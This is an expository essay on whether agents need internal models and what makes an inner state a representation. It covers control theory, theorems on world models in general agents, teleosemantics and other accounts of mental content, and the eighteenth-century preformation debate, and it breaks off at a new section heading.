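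Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's theorem also covers fewer regulators than its title suggests. If two actions lead to the same outcome, a regulator that tosses a coin between them does as well as any other, but no mapping describes it. Conant and Ashby admitted this and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". They also admitted that "model" had so many definitions that one could make almost any claim true by choosing among them.

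Even where the mapping is informative, the theorem gives little support to the premise that something inside persists. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the original version assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that can always observe the present state does not need to remember anything.

### The internal model principle

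A result from control engineering requires a more substantial model. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, studied controllers that must hold some quantity on target despite disturbances, even after small changes in the system's parameters. They proved that such a controller needs feedback about the quantity and an internal model of the dynamics of the outside signals. They called this requirement the internal model principle. Wonham and Francis's *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976) is a second paper on it.

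A car's cruise control shows why. Let e be how far the car is below its target speed, u the engine setting and d the drag of a steady hill. Ignoring air resistance, the car's speed changes at the rate

v′ = bu − d

where b is the strength of the engine. Suppose that b is 1, d is 2 and the controller sets u = 4e. The car stops slowing down only when 4e = 2, so it climbs the hill at 0.5 below its target. A designer who knows the hill can add the missing amount, u = 4e + 2, and the error disappears. But if the engine loses a fifth of its power, b falls to 0.8 and the car settles 0.125 too slow. The remedy is to replace the fixed 2 with a quantity z that grows for as long as the car is too slow:

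u = 4e + z, with z′ = e

The car and controller can't settle until e is zero. By then z has reached whatever value the hill and the engine require, which is 2 for the healthy engine and 2.5 for the weak one.

Here z models the hill only in the sense that it obeys the same equation. The drag of a steady hill stays constant, and so does z when there is no error. To cancel waves of a fixed frequency, a ship's stabiliser would need a part that oscillates at that frequency. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, explains that the controller contains a model of the "exosystem", the outside source of the signals. In this example, the exosystem is the hill rather than the car. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen show that one can split a robust controller into a "servocompensator", which contains the model, and a second part that keeps the whole system stable.

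This case supports the belief in inner states about as strongly as any of the theorems can. The quantity z belongs to an identifiable part, persists, carries information about the hill and guides the engine. Watt's governor has no such part, so under a heavier load the engine settles at a slightly lower speed. But the principle applies only when the error must fall to zero and must still do so after small changes to the system. A driver who doesn't mind being 0.125 too slow can do without z. Wonham adds that the formal versions published since the 1970s hold only within rather specialised frameworks, such as linear systems, so his own note rebuilds the principle from plain sets and functions.

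### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Many AI agents are "model-free". They learn what to do without first learning to predict what will happen, and they have no part that their designers think of as a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind reply that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

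The environment has finitely many states, and each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. It chooses each action based on its goal and the history so far, and never chooses at random. A goal is a series of sub-goals, or a choice between several such series, and the agent must achieve each sub-goal now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

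*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as still ambiguous and lists uses ranging from generated video to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

Suppose a robot works near a sticky door, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes and then swings shut again. An observer wants to find this figure without looking inside the robot. She tells the robot to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which outcome to bet on, and its first turn reveals its choice.

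| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

As the observer raises k, a perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 7. She divides 7 by ten and gets 0.7. A door that opened on 72 per cent of pushes would have produced the same switch, so ten pushes can't determine the second decimal place.

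A less competent robot gives the observer a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch as early as k = 6, since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, or as late as k = 8. The observer's estimate could therefore be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the opening turn adds another, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. The general bound on the error is

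|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate. For the door, a perfect robot at depth 21 gives an error of at most 0.145. A hundred pushes, or depth 201, bring this down to 0.046. At that depth the failure rate could rise to 0.9 before the bound was back at 0.145. So an agent that usually fails at very long tasks, but still does a tenth as well as possible, must reflect the probabilities as closely as one that never falls short at short tasks. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened on one push in a thousand, the bound at depth 201 would allow an error of 0.003, which is three times the probability itself.

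The bound is useless at n = 1 because it divides by zero, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better method exists for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the observer asks for the door to be open at the next step, the best robot does whatever is most likely to open it. When the robot pushes, she learns that pushing is at least as likely to open the door as waiting, but not how likely, because the robot would do the same if pushing worked on 70 per cent of attempts or on 20. Such a robot still satisfies the premise that something in it carries information, but it needs no world model in the theorem's sense.

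Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's bound on the error guaranteed nothing. However, the agents were model-based and chose their actions by consulting a learned table of probabilities. The test therefore shows that the procedure can find a model that is known to be there, but it doesn't test whether model-free agents have one.

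### Changing environments, random choices and blind agents

Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved a companion result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They showed that an agent that keeps solving a decision task when its environment changes in a wide range of ways must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, including what depends on what, whatever the agent's training or design. Suppose that turning on a heater warms a room and raises the reading on a thermometer within the same time step. From the transition probabilities, an agent can learn how often the two go together, which is all it needs if its goal is a warm room or a high reading. It can't learn from them whether the temperature affects the reading or the reading affects the temperature, which matters as soon as somebody warms the thermometer by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude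 that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The 2025 theorem assumed an agent that never acts at random and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because one of the observer's two bets always wins. A robot that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin therefore has a failure rate of 0.5 whatever the door is like, so the observer can't learn anything about the door from the robot's choices.

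Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The observer can offer the robot a choice between the door opening several times in a row and staying shut several times in a row, instead of counting openings. If the door opens with probability 0.7, three openings in a row have a chance of 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 chance that a single push fails, but four in a row have a chance of only 0.240. A perfect robot will therefore choose three openings over one failure, but one failure over four openings. From these two choices, the observer can work out that the door's probability of opening lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

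The extension to agents that can't see everything holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that, for the goals in the proof, the agent can do no better than make the right first choice and then move at random, so it only has to work out correctly which bet is likelier to win. But an agent that can't tell any states apart would have the same experiences however often the door opened, so it could never learn from them how often it opens. The theorem describes what such an agent would be like if it were competent, but not how it could become competent. Cifuentes adds that the agent no longer needs to know the underlying world if the goals concern only what it can observe. The result might also fail if achieving goals quickly mattered.

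These examples show how much the proof depends on the choice of goals. An agent has to reflect the door's probability because the observer asked it to bet on that probability. A mouse that is excellent at finding food might be hopeless at choosing between "at most six times" and "more than six", and the proof would then recover nothing from it. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses only n of the vast number of possible goals, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the tasks animals face form such a set.

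### A model that can be extracted and a model that is used

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that there is no model-free path to general agents. They also say it proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and does not show what, if anything, the agent uses the model for. A policy maps every combination of goal and history to an action. It describes what the agent does, and agents with very different internal workings can have the same policy.

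Two robots could both pass the door test perfectly in different ways. The first stores the number 0.7 and calculates the odds whenever it receives a goal. The second stores a list of goals with a first move beside each, which is right for k = 0 to 6 and left for k = 7 to 10. The observer recovers 0.7 from either robot, even though the second contains only the list and not the number.

To tell the robots apart, she has to open them and change what is stored inside. If she replaces the first robot's 0.7 with 0.4, its choices at k = 4, 5 and 6 all switch from right to left, and it may also start avoiding routes that go through the door. If she changes the second robot's entry for k = 6, only that choice changes. Both robots satisfy the first two premises, since the number and the list both persist and carry information about the door, but only the first has a separate state that it uses as a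 model in one decision after another.

A list that covered every goal would be too long to store. The test environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action, and any set of these can serve as a sub-goal. That makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible sub-goals, or about 10³⁰, even without counting goals that require doing things in order. A truly general agent must therefore compress its list, and one efficient way is to store each probability once and calculate from it. Efficiency is a good reason to expect real agents to resemble the first robot, but it isn't part of the theorem. Compression could also mix the probabilities together, as the two-weight network mixed its two memories. So the theorem counts against Brooks only if he meant that general agents can do without information about how the world works, and not just without a separate inner model.

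Researchers who look for world models inside trained networks make changes much like the observer's. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to changes in its model is almost the same as assuming that it already has a causal model. The objection is fair against anyone who assumes the response, but not against an observer who alters the number and watches what the robot does.

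The recovery also depends on knowing that the agent is competent. If the hinges rust so that the door opens on only 40 per cent of pushes, and the robot learns nothing new, its choices still yield 0.7. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for such cases, which assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, and one can say that the robot is wrong about the door. But because the variant assumes that the agent has a model, it can't show that agents need one.

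### Regulators that an observer can credit with beliefs

Virgo and colleagues, who work on artificial life, know of many devices that perform tasks with no apparent model. They keep Conant and Ashby's slogan but change what it means to have a model. In their setting, the agent's state determines its action, the action changes the environment, and the environment returns a sensor reading that changes the agent's state. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of the good combinations form a set that the agent and environment can never leave once they are in it.

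Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, a sensor reports only whether the room is at 20 degrees or below, which turns the thermostat on, or at 21 or above, which turns it off. The observer counts 19 to 22 degrees as good. If the thermostat starts on at 20, the room warms to 21 and the thermostat goes off. The room then cools to 20, the thermostat comes on, and the cycle repeats. Because the thermostat in this cycle is on only at 20 and off only at 21, the observer can say that when on, it "believes" the room is at 20, and when off, that it is at 21. These beliefs also change as they should, because anyone who knew that the room was at 20 with the heating on would expect 21 next.

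A second observer might choose a larger set that also includes "on at 19" and "off at 22". On her interpretation, when the thermostat is on, it believes only that the room is at 19 or 20. Both interpretations satisfy the rules, and nothing in the thermostat gives a reason to prefer either.

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and according to which its goal is always met. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, it holds for every good regulator, however complicated. Virgo and colleagues accept the drawback that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, but they insist that the patterns making the interpretation possible are real.

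Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little this can amount to. It is a good regulator of a door, so an observer can credit it with a belief, roughly that the door and its surroundings are in some state from which the door will stay open. Since the doorstop has only one state, it has this belief for as long as it exists. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The doorstop meets their definition but fails Markman and Dietrich's first condition, which requires changing internal states. So even a theorem about every good regulator can't show that they all need mediating states. Virgo and colleagues also don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, so they can't say where the thermostat falls between the doorstop and the detective.

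## What makes a mediating state a representation

In 1982 the psychologist Herbert Roitblat defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes. By that definition, every learned system contains representations. The third premise, that a state which carries information and guides behaviour is a representation, then needs no argument. Roitblat considered the assumption that such representations exist "rather innocuous".

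Ramsey (2007), a philosopher of cognitive science, answers him in *Demands on a representational theory* with an imaginary theorist who claims that representations cause most diseases. The theorist's "representations" turn out to be viruses and bacteria, which make people ill in the ways doctors already knew about. They explain a great deal, but not by standing for anything, so the theory has no representations in it. Ramsey worries that much of cognitive science uses the word this way. The word also creates expectations, such as that an animal's mistakes can come from false representations, and a mere internal change doesn't justify them.

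### The job description challenge

Ramsey asks what a state must do inside a physical system to function as a representation, a question he calls the job description challenge. A biologist who says that an organ contains a pump must explain how the supposed pump moves material from one place to another. If it only absorbs a chemical, it is a sponge. Similarly, anyone who posits a representation must show that its standing for something helps explain what it does.

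Explaining what makes a state function as a representation is a different task from explaining where its content comes from. A compass needle points to magnetic north because its position depends on the magnetic field, and somebody could fully understand that dependence without knowing what a compass is for. The needle functions as a representation because a walker reads it to find the way. There is no walker inside a brain, and if we imagined one, we would have to explain how the walker's own representations work. So an account of how a brain state functions as a representation has to mention only mechanisms.

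A definition of representation can easily be too broad. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y, for some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input and that what it does next depends on the other food he has eaten, so by Newell's rule the beer designates that food.

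Ramsey admits that his standard requires a judgement about what is recognisably representing. Talk of content has to explain something. Being able to describe a thing as a representation isn't enough, since we can also say that a rock stays put because it believes it should. But the description doesn't have to be unavoidable, because a physicist can always describe the same system in terms of atoms.

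### Receptors and tacit knowledge

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond best to small, dark, moving dots, and called them bug detectors. Neuroscientists often describe cells this way, as detectors of whatever reliably activates them. Ramsey calls this the receptor notion, and in *The receptor notion and its problems*, another chapter of his 2007 book, he argues that it is not useful for cognitive science.

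Responding reliably to something isn't enough to make a state a representation of it. A window reliably breaks when a rock hits it, but the breaking doesn't represent the rock. Fred Dretske added the condition that the system must have come to use the state, through natural selection or learning, *because* the state responds to the thing it represents. The frog's cells meet this condition, assuming that they came to control its tongue because they respond to bugs.

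A gun's firing pin also satisfies the third premise, if we let a designer's choice stand in for natural selection. Sprevak (2011) describes this counterexample of Ramsey's in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. The pin reliably moves when somebody pulls the trigger, its movement sets off the cartridge, and the designer put it there for that reason. It therefore carries information about the trigger and guides what the gun does. But the pin is a link in a causal chain, and saying that it represents the trigger doesn't help anyone understand guns better.

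This is a good reason to reject the third premise as it stands, but it doesn't settle what to say about the frog. Ramsey also imagines somebody who plants a tree where its shadow will give shade at a certain time of day. The planter uses the correlation between the shadow and the sun's position to keep cool, not to tell the time. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, replies that a state can serve a practical purpose and also provide information. Fruit flies use temperature-sensitive neurons to avoid extreme heat, but it doesn't follow that the neurons give them no information about where the heat is. Ramsey has shown that Dretske's conditions are not enough, but a state that meets them might still represent something because of what else it does. *Representation Re-construed* responds differently. It argues that it is absurd to say rusting iron represents water and oxygen, but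 that perhaps neuroscientists never meant anything so crude by a detector.

Ramsey's second target, in *Tacit representation and its problems*, is the tacit notion of representation. On this notion, a neural network's weights represent what it knows because they dispose it to give the right answers. Ramsey would agree that the weights produce the answers, but that isn't enough to make them representations. A salt crystal's structure disposes it to dissolve in water, and nobody thinks the crystal has tacit knowledge of how to dissolve.

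Morgan thinks this objection treats explicit representations too simply, as if they were words printed on a page. A conventional computer can scatter a stored sentence across its memory, and the pieces count as that sentence only because of how the processor reads them. Morgan is right that being spread out doesn't disqualify the weights. But the salt crystal is still a problem for anyone who says the weights represent merely because they produce the right answers, since the right answers are what we wanted to explain.

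### Maps, models and a toy car

Ramsey does accept one kind of inner state that needs no reader. Imagine a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car can follow an S-shaped road that it has no means of sensing. To explain why it stays on the road, we have to mention that the groove has the same shape as the road. If the road is straight where the groove bends, the car drives off it. Ramsey calls structures like this structural representations, because the system uses the relations among their parts in place of relations in the world. He finds them in older theories that treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, and thinks they are rare in neural-network theories. (Sprevak and Morgan both dispute that last claim.)

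*The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) gives a stricter version with four conditions: the structure corresponds to something that matters for a task, the correspondence guides action, the system can use the structure when the thing itself is absent, and the system can detect a mismatch. Lee and Calder don't claim that every representation must work this way. The toy car meets the first two conditions but fails the last, because it can't detect that it has left the road.

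Correspondence on its own is very cheap. Mathematicians call a mapping φ from one set of things to another a homomorphism if it preserves relations:

if a stands in relation R to b, then φ(a) stands in relation S to φ(b)

Two things can share a structure without either representing the other. Three bags of flour weighing 1, 2 and 3 kilograms can be matched with three towns on a road that runs north, so that the further south a town is, the lighter its bag. The bags would correspond just as well to three sisters in order of age. Sprevak gives the example of his car registration, whose letters share a structure with the letters of his dog's name. When two things match one for one, each also corresponds to the other, whereas a town doesn't represent the map that represents it.

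A rat's inner map of a maze might also match the arrangement of some stars. Ramsey says the map represents the maze, not the stars, because the scientist is trying to explain how the rat gets home. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists began to study rats. He prefers an account by the psychologist Randy Gallistel, which rules out the stars and the dog's name by requiring that changes in the thing represented cause changes in the representation, and that the representation control behaviour towards that thing.

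Unfortunately, a thermostat also meets Gallistel's conditions. Differences in the room's temperature cause corresponding differences in the curve of its metal strip, and the curve controls the heater. Morgan concludes that there is no real distinction between structural representations and receptors, and adds that structural representations also occur in plants. He seems right about Gallistel's version. But Lee and Calder's last two conditions do exclude the thermostat, because the strip can't be used to prepare for a temperature that the room doesn't have yet, and a thermostat with a lighted match under its strip can't detect that anything is wrong.

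### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that no amount of correspondence or responsiveness adds up to content. Their argument, which they call the hard problem of content, goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who wants a scientific explanation of content has to start from information in the sense of covariation, or correlation.
2. Covariation is everywhere.
3. Content has accuracy conditions, which the world may or may not meet.
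4. Covariation has no accuracy conditions.
5. So information in this sense is not content, and a scientific theory still has to explain where content comes from.

The forester's stumps bear out the fourth step, since the old trees with too few rings didn't make the correlation false.

The five-step argument works within its scope, but it doesn't establish Hutto and Myin's further claim that simple minds have no content at all, and that content arrives only with language and shared social practices. The third premise combines information with use, and the two together could supply content even if neither does alone. Hutto and Myin therefore need to show that use can't supply accuracy conditions either. They argue that biological function gives us only success and failure, since a heart that stops beating has failed at its function without misrepresenting anything.

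### Function, error and Swampman

Defenders of teleosemantics reply that some failures are different from a heart's. Ruth Millikan's theory focuses on the consumer, the mechanism that acts on a signal. In the frog, this is whatever moves the tongue. Natural selection favoured the mechanism because it caught food often enough, and it could do that only when there was food where the signal sent the tongue. So the signal's content is that there is food there. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past, the frog snaps at it and gets no meal. Its eye and tongue are working perfectly, but the signal is false because something outside the frog, the food, is missing.

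That isn't enough, because healthy lungs also fail in a room without oxygen, and lungs don't represent oxygen. Unlike the frog's signal, lungs do the same thing whether or not oxygen is present. The signal varies, and each variation sends the tongue to a different place, where the food has to be for the frog to catch it.

Critics find this too broad and too vague. Millikan counts the flow of adrenaline as something like a representation of situations that call for effort, and Kim Sterelny has worried that saliva would count as representing food. Ramsey adds that Millikan never explains clearly enough what it is for one part of a brain to "consume" a representation. Critics also find it unclear what the frog gets wrong. Its signal is false of the pellet if it means "food", but true if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, favours something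 closer to the second reading.

The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from Donald Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles a creature that matches Davidson molecule for molecule. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing in him has a function of the required kind, and teleosemantics implies that none of his states is about anything.

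Millikan accepts this result. David Papineau has argued that the case doesn't matter, because teleosemantics is a theory of what representation actually is. He compares it to chemistry, which tells us what water actually is and isn't refuted by imagining another liquid that looks like water. That is a fair reply to the complaint that the result sounds odd.

Swampman also raises a more general difficulty. He and Davidson are in the same physical state x, so if they face the same surroundings u, then by y = F(x, u) they do the same things. If content depends on history, it makes no difference to what either of them does next. But the job description challenge requires content to help explain behaviour. Dretske answered that content explains why a cell in a frog is connected to its tongue, not why the tongue moved just now. The tongue moved because the cell fired, and the cell is connected to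 the tongue because it responded to bugs. This is a real explanation, and it does depend on history, but much the same explanation applies to a gun's firing pin, which is there because it responds to the trigger.

### Relations that a system exploits

In his 2018 account, Shea also appeals to function but examines more precisely how a system performs it. He starts from what he calls a task function, an outcome that a system brings about robustly, from different starting points and in different conditions. Something must also have helped to keep that outcome in place, such as natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival. A state represents a condition if it correlates or structurally corresponds with that condition and this relation directly explains how the system performs the task.

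The word "directly" matters in Shea's standard. Suppose a mouse runs a maze 100 times, with food on the left or the right, and turns whichever way some inner state points. The state points towards the food in 80 runs and towards a lamp in 95, because the experimenter usually lights the lamp on the same side as the food. The correlation with the lamp is stronger, but the mouse gets a meal when it turns towards the food, wherever the lamp is lit. The lamp matters only because it tends to be where the food is. By Shea's standard, the state therefore represents which side the food is on, and it was wrong in the 20 runs in which the mouse went hungry.

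Since learning and survival count as well as ancestry, Swampman starts to acquire functions once the results of his actions begin to affect what he does later. He still has none at the moment the lightning strikes, which is less embarrassing than having none for life but isn't nothing. Shea leaves conscious states and ordinary beliefs aside, and his account is meant for unconscious processes such as those that keep us from bumping into people on the street. (He has proposed related conditions for genes.)

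The main objection is that the word "wrong" adds nothing to the explanation. In 80 runs the state pointed to the food and the mouse ate, in 20 it pointed elsewhere and the mouse didn't, and we can say all this without mentioning content. Shea rightly argues that a purely neural description leaves out why a pattern of activity should produce this particular behaviour, which depends on the animal's surroundings. But a sceptic can describe the cells, the food and the correlation between them without calling any run a misrepresentation. Whether she loses anything by this depends on how varied the behaviour is, as the honeybee example will show.

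### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan takes a more relaxed view, in which a good part of the dispute disappears. Her paper on how to think about mental content separates the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the everyday subject matter that researchers attach to it. One of her examples is a network of brain cells that keeps the eyes steady by adding up their movements:

position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

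If the eye turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second, the mechanism adds 10 degrees to its total. If the same mechanism were given the speed of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, it would add 10 metres in half a second. It computes an integral in both cases, and Egan counts this as part of the theory proper. She calls the claim that the total stands for the eye's position a "gloss", which scientists add because they want to know how the animal sees.

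This makes the third premise a claim about which descriptions are useful, and it explains why biologists can keep talking about representations before philosophers settle what they are. But it also makes error a matter of description. When Xu and colleagues' mice ran to a spot that had never held food, the mistake would be in the scientists' gloss rather than in the mice. The mathematics also requires interpretation, because brain cells contain no numbers and somebody has to decide which firing rate counts as 10. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, says Egan's view also leaves open what makes a system suitable for such a gloss.

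### How the first representation could arise

Wu's own argument, from March 2026, is about how representation began. At one time nothing on Earth represented anything, and now some things do. Wu claims that the main theories can't explain this change without assuming that it has already happened. A theory that tries to explain how a system first acquired a representation, R, will at some point use a concept that applies only to systems that already have some representational organisation, R\*. Explaining R\* then requires R\*\*, and so on. It doesn't help to say that R\* is innate, because then we have to ask how it evolved.

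Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation but argues that teleosemantics is still circular. Selection can give a state content only if its consumers, the other parts of the system that use it, already use it in the right way. Wu describes this as using the state as a guiding representation, so the account presupposes the representation it is meant to explain.

But the description is optional. An early single-celled organism might have a pigment that changes shape in light. In some of its descendants, a mutation links the pigment to the tail, so that they tend to swim towards the light, where they can feed. They leave more offspring, and after many generations the link is there *because* it took their ancestors to the light. The pigment's state now has a function and a consumer, and we can explain how it got them using only chemistry and a count of offspring. Wu would ask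 why the pigment now represents light rather than just having a complicated set of causes and effects. That is a good question, but it is Ramsey's question about whether these conditions are enough, and it doesn't show that the explanation is circular.

Wu sets a higher standard for these states than Millikan does. They must be about something, the system must use them in a way that is sensitive to what they are about, and their errors must register within the system's own organisation, not just with an observer. The pigment clearly fails the last requirement. A theory that explains how cells came to have such pigments still has to explain how some of the cells' descendants came to notice their own mistakes. Wu is concerned with large language models as well as animals, because the models perform well but it is unclear whether they have gone through any such change.

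### Five cases

The table compares several cases to make the disagreements easier to judge. It shows whether each one carries information, whether something in the system uses it, whether it can be wrong, and whether its being wrong explains why the system fails.

| Case | Carries information? | Used? | Can be wrong? | Error explains failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree rings | Yes, about the tree's age | Not by the tree | No | No |
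| Firing pin | Yes, about the trigger | Yes, it sets off the cartridge | Only in the sense that it can move when nobody pulls the trigger | No, the causal story is enough |
| Thermostat strip | Yes, about the room's temperature | Yes, it works the switch | Yes, given what the designer wanted | A little |
| Honeybee dance | Yes, about the direction and distance of food | Yes, by other bees | Yes | Yes |
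| Hippocampal place cells | Yes, about where the animal is | Probably, in finding its way | Yes | Probably |

The honeybee's waggle dance is the clearest case on the list, although it is a signal between animals rather than a state inside one. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and runs along the comb, waggling. If she runs 30 degrees to the right of straight up, the food is 30 degrees to the right of the sun, and the longer she waggles, the further away it is. In 2001, Harald Esch and colleagues reported making bees fly to their food through a short tunnel with a busy pattern on its walls. The bees saw so much pattern go past that they danced as if they had flown much further, and the bees that followed their dances searched much too far away.

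We could trace how the waggling affected each follower's nerves and wings without the idea of content. But the followers don't all make the same movements. One flies into a gust of wind and another goes round a tree, but they are all heading for the same place, where there is no food. We can work out where to look for all of them if we know that the dance gave the wrong distance. The sceptic about Shea's account gives up this way of predicting where they will go if she refuses to speak of error.

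Place cells are a similar case, though the evidence is less direct. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Lee and Calder say that the strength of the connections between the cells varies with the distances between places, that rats can use this map to plan a route, and that the map changes after a route has turned out badly. In 1987 John O'Keefe and Andrew Speakman recorded place cells in a cross-shaped maze and found that when the rats had no cues to go by, the cells' firing tended to match the arm the rat chose, even if it was the wrong one. A map rotated by 90 degrees would explain such a mistake and predict others from any starting point in the maze. But the recordings don't by themselves show that the cells caused the choice.

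With a firing pin there is nothing similar to explain. If a dropped gun goes off, we could say that the pin falsely registered a pull of the trigger, but this would help us predict only the shot, which we could already predict from the pin's movement. The case for calling the thermostat's strip a representation is only slightly stronger. The strip has one effect, on one switch, and "the strip was hot" explains why the heater stayed off about as well as "the strip misrepresented the room".

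So the third premise needs an extra condition. A state that carries information and guides behaviour represents something if the system uses it to produce varied behaviour whose success depends on how that thing is, so that a single error in the state would explain many different failures. The robot that stored a single number for its sticky door meets this condition, but the robot with a list of first moves doesn't. The condition is a matter of degree. If the thermostat's strip also controlled the windows, the blinds and a fan, there would be a better case that it represents the room's temperature.

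## Preformation and epigenesis as accounts of where form comes from

One way to explain a mouse's shortcut is that the mouse had a map of the ground inside it before it set off. Biologists have tried the same kind of explanation on embryos. A newly laid hen's egg has no beak, wings or heart, yet three weeks later a chick with all three hatches from it. Preformation is the view that the chick's form was present or laid out in the egg from the start. According to epigenesis, the form arises during development from material that did not have it.

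People who argue about preformation often confuse three claims. *Pre-existence* is the claim that the egg contains the animal itself in miniature, so that it only has to grow. *Part-by-part layout* is the claim that the egg contains something for each part of the adult, which need not resemble that part. *Predetermination* is the claim that the egg's starting state determines how the adult will turn out, as long as its surroundings stay within the normal range.

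Predetermination can hold without the other two. Suppose you fill in one square on the top row of a sheet of squared paper, and on each row below you fill in a square if exactly one of the two squares diagonally above it is full. The first five rows have 1, 2, 2, 4 and 2 full squares, and after a few dozen rows the paper shows triangles inside triangles. The first square and the rule predetermine this pattern, since they allow no other. But neither contains a triangle, and no part of the rule corresponds to any particular triangle. The embryologist Thomas Hunt Morgan wrote in 1901 that even a purely epigenetic process may be predetermined in the egg (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development*, 2022).

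A part-by-part layout can also exist without predetermination. Pagnotta (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of ‘Information’ in Biology*, mentions that alligator eggs kept at 86 degrees Fahrenheit produce only females, whereas eggs at other temperatures can produce males. Even if such an egg had a separate item for every organ of both sexes, its starting state wouldn't determine which organs the alligator develops.

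### Bonnet, Wolff and the invisible miniature

The eighteenth-century dispute was mainly about pre-existence. Aristotle had watched chicks develop and concluded that the early egg contains no miniature chick, and most scholars had agreed with him. But in 1694 Nicolaas Hartsoeker published a picture of a tiny man inside a sperm, and many naturalists came to believe in such miniatures, though some placed them in the egg instead.

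Charles Bonnet, a preformationist, and Caspar Friedrich Wolff, an epigenesist, both studied chick embryos and largely agreed about what they saw. Parts of the embryo became visible one after another, and Wolff concluded that they had formed in that order. Bonnet thought they had been there all along and had only grown large enough to see. More observation could not settle the dispute, because a preformationist who failed to find a heart in a young egg could say it was still too small to see under the microscope.

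Bonnet had a good reason to prefer the less obvious conclusion, that the chick already existed in the egg. Many thinkers of the time wanted to explain nature by matter in motion alone, and nobody could say how matter in motion might organise itself into a chick. If the chick already existed, it only had to be fed. Wolff, who held that the chick formed from unformed material, had to propose an "essential force" that gave the material shape. The embryologist Oscar Hertwig took Wolff's side in *The Biological Problem of To-day*, published in German in 1894, but admitted that such forces were "empty words".

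Wolff replied that preformation explained even less. If God had made every chick at the creation and hidden it until its time came, every chick was a delayed miracle. The theory also required each miniature to contain the miniatures of its offspring, and so on for all future generations. If an egg is a tenth of a millimetre across and each egg is a thousand times wider than the one inside it, the egg two generations later would be about as wide as an atom. Hertwig points out that Wolff couldn't have made this objection, because nobody had yet measured molecules and mathematics sets no limit to smallness.

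Better microscopes eventually ruled out the miniature, but in 1885 the embryologist Wilhelm Roux saw that preformation was still possible. When an embryo becomes visibly more complex, it may be gaining complexity, or its existing complexity may be becoming visible. Epigenesis correctly described how embryos look as they develop, but an apparently simple egg could still have a hidden structure as complicated as the animal.

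### Weismann's determinants

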